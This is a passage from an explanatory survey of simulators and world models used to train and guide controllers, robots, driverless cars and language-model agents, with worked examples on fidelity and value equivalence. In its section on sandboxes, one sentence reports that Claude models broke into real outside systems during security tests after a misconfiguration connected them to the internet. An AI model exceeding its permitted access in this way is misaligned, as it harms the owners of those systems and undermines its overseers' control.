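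Later work has extended the approach to other machines and problems. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, addressed an instability that can disrupt the plasma. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller trained in a different simulator, NSFsim, for a tokamak in San Diego. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used a learned model of the plasma to plan safe shutdowns. In a "predict-first" experiment, researchers predict the result before the run, so they can't adjust the model afterwards to fit it.

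*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares a learned controller with the PID controller already in use. A PID controller is a standard design that reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. The study's simulator combined physical equations with data from earlier runs of the machine, which makes it closer to a digital twin. In simulation, the learned controller followed the target position about as accurately as the PID controller, but it consistently put less demand on the control coil. Adding integral feedback again made the learned controller more robust to differences between the simulator and the machine. The researchers then ran it on EXL-50U itself.

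### Domain randomisation

Tracey and colleagues didn't know the exact properties of each plasma in advance. They therefore changed three of them at random between simulated runs, including the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, and added noise to the sensors and power supplies at every step. This is *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator instead of the single most likely one. If $\theta$ stands for the simulator's parameters and $J(\pi,\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns with those parameters, training looks for

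$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big],$$

where $P$ is the range of parameters that the engineers choose to cover.

Suppose the cooling plant's engineers think $U$ is equally likely to be 4 or 5. If the policy can use only one fixed setting, about 64 kW gives the smallest average squared error. This leaves the office 1.0 °C too cold if $U$ is 4 and 1.2 °C too warm if it is 5. A policy that receives thermometer readings can do better by starting near 64 kW and then adjusting. Training on both values rewards this adjustment, while training on a single value would let the policy learn one setting without using the thermometer.

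A wide range of parameters can make a policy too cautious, while a narrow one may exclude the real machine's values. Randomising $U$ also does not specifically prepare the policy for sunlight unless the simulator includes it. As another precaution, Tracey and colleagues mention writing the reward to steer the controller away from conditions that the simulator models poorly.

Robot makers use the same method for objects that are hard to measure. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task, such as packing a box with two arms, as a simulation, then varies the objects' appearance and arrangement, the clutter, the physics and the camera angle. World Labs reports that policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, worked on several kinds of physical robot. The company also used its simulations to predict which policies would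 do better on real hardware.

### Waymo's simulators and its road record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses simulation to prepare its driving software and to decide whether a new version is ready for the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes replaying recorded drives with different software in control. The company considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone, and it used a closed track to check the simulator's assumptions about how its cars behave. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of simulated conflicts in which each candidate version had to be tested. Waymo compared the resulting collisions and serious injuries with preset limits, and checked how the scenarios differed from those for earlier areas of operation.

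In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a learned simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera images and lidar, the laser measurements a Waymo car uses to judge distance. Engineers can take a recorded drive and ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also create events the cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo's announcement shows many such scenes but gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

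Tests of other driving models show why those figures would be useful. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) started two models, Vista and GEM, from scenes just before real accidents. The models predicted a collision in only 9% and 12% of their simulated futures. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a model can fit them well without learning how crashes happen. A new model trained on accident videos predicted a collision in 86% of futures that began half a second before impact. It also predicted collisions in 8% of futures from similar but uneventful clips, compared with 2% for the older models. A planner that used the new model would miss fewer dangers but reject more safe manoeuvres.

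Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its human benchmarks exclude freeways. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These numbers reflect everything Waymo does, including road testing and remote support staff, so they don't isolate the contribution of simulation.

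On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on the Route 101 freeway near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

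It is unclear from the incidents whether the simulator was at fault. It might have represented closures badly, or Waymo might never have simulated these layouts. The simulations might also have been accurate, and the problem might have been in the cars' sensing or in the rules for releasing software. Similar incidents had led to an earlier pause in May. Waymo then made corrections and began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July, but according to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the cars kept entering construction zones. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows regulators that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

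## Language models as simulators of websites, software and people

A language model can often make a good guess at the page a shopping site will show after a click, or at a colleague's reply to an email, because it has trained on a vast number of web pages, program outputs and conversations. Nobody can write equations for these responses the way engineers can for a cooling plant or a tokamak. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent first uses a model to predict the next page, and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge. An agent can also use a model to predict the effect of a command before running it, or of a message before sending it.

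*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) writes the prediction as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t).$$

Here $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions, $a_t$ is the candidate action, and $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. The predicted observation $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ might be a terminal's output, a sentence about what changes on a page, or code that a browser can display as a screen.

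### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer around such predictions. It repeats five steps:

1. A language model receives a screenshot of the current page and proposes several actions.
2. The model reviews its list and drops actions that aren't worth simulating.
3. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
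4. A language model scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score, observes the real page and starts again.

In one example from a shopping site, the candidate actions are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8, which is what three judgements of "complete" and two of "on track" would average. The loop is a form of model predictive control in which the predictions are sentences, rather than hidden states as in TD-MPC2.

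WebDreamer, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for every role, completed 23.6% of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of three test websites, compared with 17.6% for an agent that simply acted on each page. On live websites, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25% on another 104. A tree search that clicked through the actual test websites, resetting them to try alternatives, completed slightly more VisualWebArena tasks (26.2%). But it took about 750 seconds per task on the classified-ads site, compared with 184 for WebDreamer, and it relied on resets, which aren't possible on live websites.

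WebDreamer performed best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps, a language model had to propose further actions on pages that existed only as descriptions, and it tended to choose helpful-sounding actions that those pages didn't offer. Every plan then seemed to be going well, so the scores no longer distinguished good first clicks from bad ones.

Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions. A program clicked and typed at random on websites, and another model described what changed after each action, which produced 3.1 million training examples. Dreamer-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three sets of tasks. Others have built similar systems. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes one called WMA, which scores its predictions with a trained value model instead of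 a prompted judge. *Seer* (2026) predicts what research tools would return, so that a small agent can compare possible calls before making any.

### What the screen doesn't show

A program's screen reveals only part of its state. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CC*, describe a real phone and a simulator of it as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = W(H_t, a_t).$$

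The state $s_t$ includes the phone's apps, settings and saved items, while $o_t$ is just the screen. The simulator $W$ receives $H_t$, the history of screens and actions, instead of $s_t$. Deleting a file, for example, may produce no visible output, but it changes the result of every later command that needs the file.

Some of a website's state sits on a server that outsiders can't inspect. Two customers can click the same button on identical checkout pages, and one will get a receipt while the other gets an error because their bank declined the card. If 3% of cards fail, a simulator that always predicts a receipt will be right 97% of the time, and more training on checkout pages won't help it predict which purchases will fail. The cooling plant's engineers had a similar problem with sunlight and could add a sensor, but a shop won't usually give a visiting agent access to its customers' bank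 details.

Websites also change faster than physical systems. The seals on an office window wear out over years, whereas an online shop can change its prices or move its checkout button overnight. A model trained on last year's pages may then give a fluent but outdated description of the site.

These difficulties show up in tests of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a simulator that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, websites, search engines and other software. The team compared its predictions, and those of other leading models, with what the real systems returned. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best score for any model was 68 on software engineering but only 38 on web search, where the correct answer depends on constantly changing pages. Even these scores overstate how useful the predictions would be for planning. The scoring required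 exact matches for results such as calculations, but it accepted any plausible version number for software already installed, and an agent may need the real number to decide whether a program will run.

Errors also accumulate when a simulator builds on its own predictions. Fu and colleagues started simulators from real phone screens and had them predict the results of recorded actions one after another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 99.6 out of 100 for producing readable, usable screens, but no model scored above 17 on a measure of whether the recorded actions could still be carried out. Typical failures included drifting into the wrong app, losing something the user had saved, and returning to a home screen where the next app was missing. Including earlier screens and actions in the input helped, but not enough to make the predicted sequences reliable.

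The form of the prediction matters too. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) found that image generators reproduced the look of a phone screen much better than its text. A predicted checkout page with the right layout but the wrong price would be of little use to a shopper.

*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters out some of its own bad predictions. The system generates several pictures of what might follow an action, then asks the same model which action would lead from the current picture to each predicted one. It discards any picture for which the model names a different action. On six navigation and object-moving tasks, planning this way succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 41% when the same base model reasoned only in text. The check works for visible effects, such as a block moving to the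 wrong place, but it wouldn't detect that a bank is about to decline a card.

### How much the predictions help

An agent that simulates its options also has to compare them, and the comparison alone may improve its choices. Gu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o score proposed actions directly, without simulating their outcomes. This gave only a small gain over acting without comparison, so they concluded that simulation was essential.

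Later tests with stronger comparisons give less credit to prediction. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran agents on 360 desktop tasks. One copy of a language model proposed three actions at each step and another copy, the judge, picked one. Some judges saw written predictions. Others saw real screenshots of what each action would lead to, which the researchers obtained by saving the virtual machine, trying the action and restoring the machine. No visual simulator could predict the next screen better than that. The researchers also gave some agents a tutorial for the task. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 steps per task:

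| What the judge saw | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Written prediction, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Written prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Seeing two real steps ahead added about three percentage points when the agent had no tutorial, but almost nothing when it had one. WebDreamer's method, adapted to the desktop, scored 47.0% with one predicted step and 47.5% with two, about the same as with no predictions. A tutorial already describes what to do and often what will happen next, so the judge needs predictions less.

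Nguyen and colleagues then examined 2,116 failures by agents that had seen real future screenshots. The most common cause was misjudging whether the task was finished. For instance, an agent would stop early because it wrongly believed the current screen met the instructions. The next most common was failing to work out from the future screenshots which action made progress. Another language model sorted the failures, so the categories are approximate. All the agents used Qwen models without any special training in judging, and a stronger or better-trained judge might make better use of the same screenshots.

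Training a judge can also make prediction unnecessary. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, used examples of good choices to train a model that ranks actions directly. This judge raised the success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on which model proposed the actions, and did better than looking ahead with a world model. On apps not included in the training, every version that used predictions did worse than ranking actions by the proposing model's confidence in them.

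In these experiments the researchers decided when to simulate, but in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide. They gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 an exact copy of the environment in four tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes onto targets. The agents could try any action in the copy before taking it for real.

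Six of the nine models did worse on average with this perfect simulator than without it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 improved only from 47% to 48% overall, although its success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, while the smallest Qwen model used it in about 7% of them. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered average scores further.

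The agents often simulated only the action they already favoured instead of comparing alternatives. They also replanned repeatedly without making progress. The more often they called the simulator, the less likely they were to succeed, perhaps partly because they called it more when they were already stuck. Newer models may well handle the choice better, as GPT-5's results on the frozen lake suggest. The simulator made no errors, so inaccurate simulation can't explain the failures.

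### Synthetic environments for training agents

An agent can also train inside a language model, much as Dreamer's policy trains inside its world model. The agent issues commands or clicks links, the language model generates the responses, and the agent trains on the sessions that went well. It can practise cancelling orders or deleting accounts without affecting a real customer.

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web simulator on just over a million recorded sessions, mostly from the open web. To create practice material, the researchers made specific tasks vague, for example by changing "book a flight to London on 15 March" to "book a flight somewhere". An agent pursued the vague goal in the simulator, and a language model then wrote a specific task matching what the agent had done. The agent attempted that task, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts.

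Training on 8,000 of these sessions raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. Using the same simulator to look ahead before each action helped much less. On a set of simpler web tasks, it raised success from 64.3% to 65.5% with GPT-4o as the judge, and to 67.5% with GPT-5. Xiao and colleagues concluded that web simulators are more useful for producing training data than for choosing actions. They also warn that their simulator is too optimistic and tends to predict whatever outcome the agent seems to want. Their filter wouldn't necessarily catch this, because an attempt can succeed in the simulator only because the simulator is too optimistic.

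A simulator can model a fictional world. For Qwen-AgentWorld, the Qwen Team invented 1,000 such worlds, including one with a 2029 ranking of nonexistent smartphones, and trained a search agent entirely on made-up search results. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to learn to search. On real search tasks, its score for finding the correct items rose from 34 to 50. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached about 46.

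The Qwen Team had told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open the pages themselves. The agent trained on the live search engine often found enough in the results and opened fewer pages as training went on. Part of the simulator's advantage therefore came from making practice harder than real search. Without such instructions, training in the simulator could fail to improve the agent. On one set of tasks involving office and other software, success fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after ordinary simulated training, but rose to 36.1% when the instructions specified the hidden state and the errors to introduce.

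The evidence for simulated practice is otherwise fairly broad. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which as few as 1,000 simulated sessions were as useful for training as the same number of real ones. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) extends the approach to images, using image generators to produce sequences of screens and filtering out the defective ones.

A related idea is to train the agent itself to predict what its actions will do. After the Qwen Team trained one model this way, the model completed 39.6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 33.3%, and its predictions became more accurate. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better predictions explain the better results and found only weak support for that explanation.

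Researchers rewarded a small model for predicting what would happen next in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. A second copy, trained to predict wrong outcomes taken from unrelated moments in the game, became much worse at prediction but still reached 34.6%. A third copy, rewarded at random, reached 30.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than learning how the game works. All the trained copies considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often. Training on correct outcomes gave a small advantage on single attempts, but it disappeared when each model had many tries.

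### Running real code in a sandbox

Nguyen and colleagues' virtual machines were sandboxes, which respond correctly even to a click on a button that nobody has described in writing. Restored machines differed from the originals in fewer than 1% of the states the team checked, mostly in details such as advertisements. Sandboxes are slower and harder to set up than language models, and few people can obtain a private copy of their bank's website. The Qwen Team suggests using language models when the software is private or the action can't be undone.

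Language models and sandboxes also carry different risks. A language model can predict that a command would delete a database without running it, but a sandbox executes the command, so its safety depends on how well it is isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

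### Simulated people

A sandbox can't show how a person would react to a message, so researchers have tried to simulate particular people by giving a language model information about them and asking it how they would answer new questions. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, although it rarely meets the National Academies' definition, since nobody updates it as the person changes.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model was therefore about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing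 their own answers. When given only facts such as age, sex and political views, the model reached 71% on the same measure.

A larger set of tests was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with members of a panel of about 2,000 Americans, whose twins drew on their answers to about 500 earlier questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, but the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2. If nearly everyone rates a product 4 out of 5, for example, a twin that always answers 4 will be accurate without capturing any difference between people. Twins built from demographic facts alone were just as accurate as the detailed ones, but their answers correlated less with those of their humans.

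Predicting people's average answers is easier than predicting individual ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The experiments measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's support for a policy. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, so the model wasn't merely recalling results from its training data.

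Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. If one person's simulated twin is too enthusiastic and another's is too gloomy, the predicted average difference between two messages may still be right. Simulated readers could therefore help a charity choose which appeal to send to a million people, but they are much less useful to an agent deciding whether to send a blunt email to one particular colleague. Survey answers may also differ from behavior, since someone who says that an appeal would persuade them to donate may not do so.

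### The Lucas critique

When a simulation of people is used to choose a policy, the policy can also change how those people behave. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model fitted to behaviour under one government policy may fail once the government adopts another. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises unexpectedly. But a government that deliberately keeps inflation high won't keep unemployment down for long, because firms and workers come to expect the inflation and build it into prices and wages.

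Suppose a shop sells 100 jackets a day at £100 each, and 180 on days when it offers a surprise 20% discount. A simulator trained on these sales predicts that a discount every Friday would increase weekly revenue from £70,000 to £74,400. But customers soon learn the pattern. If half of those who would have bought on other days wait for Friday, the shop sells 300 jackets at full price and 480 at £80, and takes only £68,400. The simulator correctly predicted the effect of a surprise discount, but its training data didn't show how customers behave when they expect one.

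In the notation of Markov decision processes, the planner learns how customers respond under the old policy $\pi_0$ and looks for the best new policy on the assumption that those responses won't change:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(p_{\pi_0}).$$

The shop actually earns $V^{\hat{\pi}}(p_{\hat{\pi}})$, because the new policy changes the probabilities. Retraining on the new sales figures would correct the forecast for Friday discounts, but not for the next policy the planner picks. Similarly, if customers discover that an AI agent grants a refund after the third complaint, more of them will complain three times.

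One response is to include people's expectations in the state. A prompt could tell a language model that each simulated customer knows the shop cuts its prices every Friday, and the model might well predict that the customer would wait. But the studies of survey twins covered people's responses to a question or a message, not changes in their habits after months under a new policy. The shop could find out more by trying Friday discounts in one town until customers there learn to expect them.

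## Which prediction errors change a decision

Every simulator described so far gets something wrong, but only some of the errors lead to a worse decision. The kitchen simulator that halved every drop rate would still have led to the right grip, while the one that left out condensation led to a bad one. A simulator's fidelity is how well it matches reality in a stated respect, so it can be high in one respect and low in another.

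### Four kinds of fidelity

Let $J(a)$ be the expected total score from carrying out plan $a$ in reality, and $\hat{J}(a)$ the simulator's prediction of that score. People use "fidelity" for four different conditions:

| What matches reality | Condition |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Simulated observations, taken together, look like real recordings |
| Next state | $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) \approx p(s' \mid s, a)$ |
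| Outcome | $\hat{J}(a) \approx J(a)$ for each plan |
| Ranking | $\hat{J}(a) > \hat{J}(b)$ whenever $J(a) > J(b)$ |

A simulator can generate realistic video and still predict the wrong next state. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, imagine one that produces excellent video of a robot picking things up but shows much the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives, even when the command is to open its fingers.

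A simulator can predict most next states correctly and still misjudge a plan. Suppose a robot carries a glass for 30 steps, with a 1% chance at each step that the glass slips and breaks. A simulator that never predicts a slip is right about the next state 99% of the time, but it predicts that the plan will certainly succeed. The glass actually survives all 30 steps only $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ of the time. If success is worth 10 points and a broken glass −50, the simulator values the plan at 10 points, while its true expected value is about −5.6.

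A simulator can predict outcomes accurately and still rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose two plans are worth 6.8 and 6.5 points, and the simulator predicts 6.6 and 6.7. Both predictions are within 0.2 points of the true value, but the planner picks the worse plan. The robot loses only 0.3 points by making this choice once, but 300 if it repeats it a thousand times.

The ranking can also be right when the predicted outcomes are wrong. In *ProWorld* (2026), a video simulator ranked 12 combinations of robot policy and task in almost the correct order (rank correlation 0.94), but overestimated the success rates of the weak ones. According to the paper's fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would have scored about 19% in simulation. A planner carries out only the top-ranked plan, so ranking two bad plans in the wrong order does no harm.

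The next-state condition also depends on which actions a test includes. Yu and colleagues point out that comparing predictions with recordings kept out of the training data tests only the actions that somebody chose.

### Video quality and task success

Appearance is the easiest of the four to measure, and tests of robot simulators have relied on it heavily. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether appearance predicts usefulness. It scored 14 world models on 16 measures of video quality, such as sharpness, smooth motion and accurate depth, and averaged each model's scores into one number. It also tested whether the models could plan. Each model generated a video of a two-armed robot doing a task, a second network worked out which actions would produce that video, and an ordinary physics simulator carried out those actions.

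The study found a correlation of 0.36 between video score and planning success, as quoted in *Motubrain* (2026). With at most 14 models, that figure is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. A model can do well on both. Motubrain itself ranked first on the video score, and the same network succeeded in 95.8% of attempts on 50 simulated tasks when it controlled the robot directly.

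Some of the video measures are weak tests of whether a prediction is right. WorldArena's "action following" score rises when three different instructions produce three different-looking videos, even if none shows what would really happen. *World-in-World* (2025) tested models by the success of agents that used them, and found that responding correctly to actions mattered more than visual quality. Further training on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise calls visual plausibility a weak proxy for usefulness in control.

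Yu and colleagues reviewed roughly forty papers that used world models to train, test or guide robots, and found that only about a dozen checked whether the model ranked policies correctly. The most common evidence of a model's quality was its output's similarity to recorded video and the robot's final success rate. The success rate is closer to what matters, but it also depends on the planner, the reward and the training data, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributed.

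### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning researchers have a precise account of which errors a planner can tolerate. Many planning methods repeat one calculation. They start with a value for every state and work out what each state is worth one step earlier under a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value-equivalent* to reality, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if it gives the same result:

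$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi} v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi} v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions will compute the same values with the model as with the true probabilities.

Suppose a glass can be in two states, on the counter or on the tray, and a robot can lift it or slide it. These are the true probabilities that the glass is on the tray afterwards:

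| Where the glass starts | Lift | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tray | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Without discounting or step rewards, if the glass is worth 10 points in either place, the calculation gives 10 whatever the probabilities are. A model with all four probabilities wrong is then value-equivalent to reality.

Now suppose the tray is worth 10 and the counter 0, and the only policy to evaluate is "always lift". Its correct expected values are 8 from the counter and 9 from the tray. An adequate model needs 0.8 and 0.9 in the "lift" column but can have anything in the "slide" column. Even with 0.99 there, the model gives the correct values for "always lift". But a planner that uses this model to choose between lifting and sliding will slide the glass off the counter, which works only 30% of the time.

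Adding "always slide" to the list of policies forces the other column to be 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves only the true model. In general, each pair of a policy and a value function gives one equation per state, so the set of adequate models shrinks as policies or value functions are added. The choice of policies also matters. A policy that tosses a coin between lifting and sliding tests only the average of the two, which is 0.55 from the counter. A model that swapped 0.8 and 0.3 would pass that test and recommend the wrong action.

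Value equivalence is useful because a small network can't predict everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that training a model to make the observed transitions as likely as possible can miss an adequate model that the same network could represent. This training fits the model to all policies and functions at once, including ones the planner will never use, so the result is a compromise. In three small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions. On two of the tasks, the advantage was largest for the most restricted models.

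*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosened the requirement so that the model only has to give each policy on the list its correct long-run value, $\hat{v}_{\pi} = v_{\pi}$. Many models can meet this condition even when the list contains every possible policy, because a model may predict anything about features that never affect reward, such as the background of an image. The best policy in any of these models is also the best in reality.

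Checking the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, is enough. But ten states with ten actions each allow ten billion of them, and leaving out one can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal policy. The model therefore has to be accurate for the optimal policy before the planner has found it.

MuZero's training roughly aims at this condition, but its data come from its own play, so its model makes errors about unfamiliar policies. He et al. found that these errors limit how much planning can improve on MuZero's existing policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also describes a 2025 analysis of the usual training losses for such models, including MuZero's, which found that the model with the lowest loss is not necessarily the one with the most accurate values.

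### The same total error in different places

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, directly tested how much the location of an error matters. They built an 8-by-8 grid with a wall across it, where an agent has to pick up a key, open the wall's only door and reach a goal within 60 steps. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them affect the decision: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as the position of an object that moves at random.

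The researchers used the same planner with every model. In the main experiment, it simulated all 256 sequences of four moves and looked up the exact value of each predicted end state. It then made the best sequence's first move in the real grid and planned again. It rounded predicted positions to the nearest cell and ignored the six distracting numbers.

For 48 of their 55 models, Wang and colleagues took the true rules and added random noise at every simulated step, with separate settings for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. Total error is the squared prediction error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten simulated steps. *Decision-relevant prediction error* uses weights instead:

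$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of simulated steps, $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of number $j$ at step $t$, and $s_{t,j}$ is the true value. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much the value of a state changes when only number $j$ changes. The agent's horizontal position has the largest weight, 0.29, and all six distractions have a weight of 0.

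These four models show the contrast. Each figure for success comes from 300 attempts.

| Noise added | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| On irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Much more on irrelevant numbers | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The two middle models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The last model has twelve times their total error, yet planning with it works as well as planning with the true rules.

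Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model with less error always succeeded more often. Among the 48 noisy models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

Even relevant errors did no harm when they were small. Success stayed at 97% when the noise on positions was 0.1 cells per step, because rounding removed it. Success fell to 85% at 0.2 cells and 46% at 0.3, as more predictions landed in the wrong cell. Looking further ahead made the problem worse because the noise built up with each simulated move.

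Wang and colleagues then kept the same world but changed the task so that one of the distractions, a colour that stayed fixed throughout each attempt, determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a trap. They compared two models, one with noise on the colour and the other with noise on a different, irrelevant number. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with the noisy colour fell to 82% and the other stayed at 97%, although the noisy-colour model had slightly less total error.

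The planner never reads the six distracting numbers, so errors in them can't affect its choices. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the main result is true by definition. A planner that scores whole images might well react to an irrelevant change in the background.

They also knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, about 40% of the weight went to distractions, and the measure did no better than total error. One mistake in a hand-made list could do similar harm. Adding the colour to the relevant numbers for the original task weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the noisy models were about equally wrong on all six.

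The measure also missed rare events that decide the outcome. One neural network learned from 12,000 random moves, few of which picked up the key. Its average error was small on every number it predicted. But when the agent reached the key, the network predicted a carrying value of 0.19, and the door opened only above 0.5. Every simulated route to the goal therefore stopped at the door, and the agent never succeeded. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven networks in the main comparison, and the network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded 4% of the time.

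### Scoring a simulator by the choices it leads to

One way to avoid listing the relevant features is to let a simulator make choices and see how they turn out. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, does this with multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the simulator a short history of observations and five action sequences, four that look alike and one that is random. Reka has already run all five in the environment. The simulator predicts the reward for each, a fixed rule picks the sequence with the highest prediction, and the score depends on what that sequence really earned:

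$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{picked}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

In one question, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences earn real rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, where the last is the random sequence. Most bring the gripper near the button but barely press it. Regret is 0 for picking the best sequence and 1 for doing no better than the random one, so a simulator that ranks the second sequence highest gets $(620-272)/(620-33) \approx 0.59$. A second score measures how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones, to detect simulators that pick a good sequence by luck.

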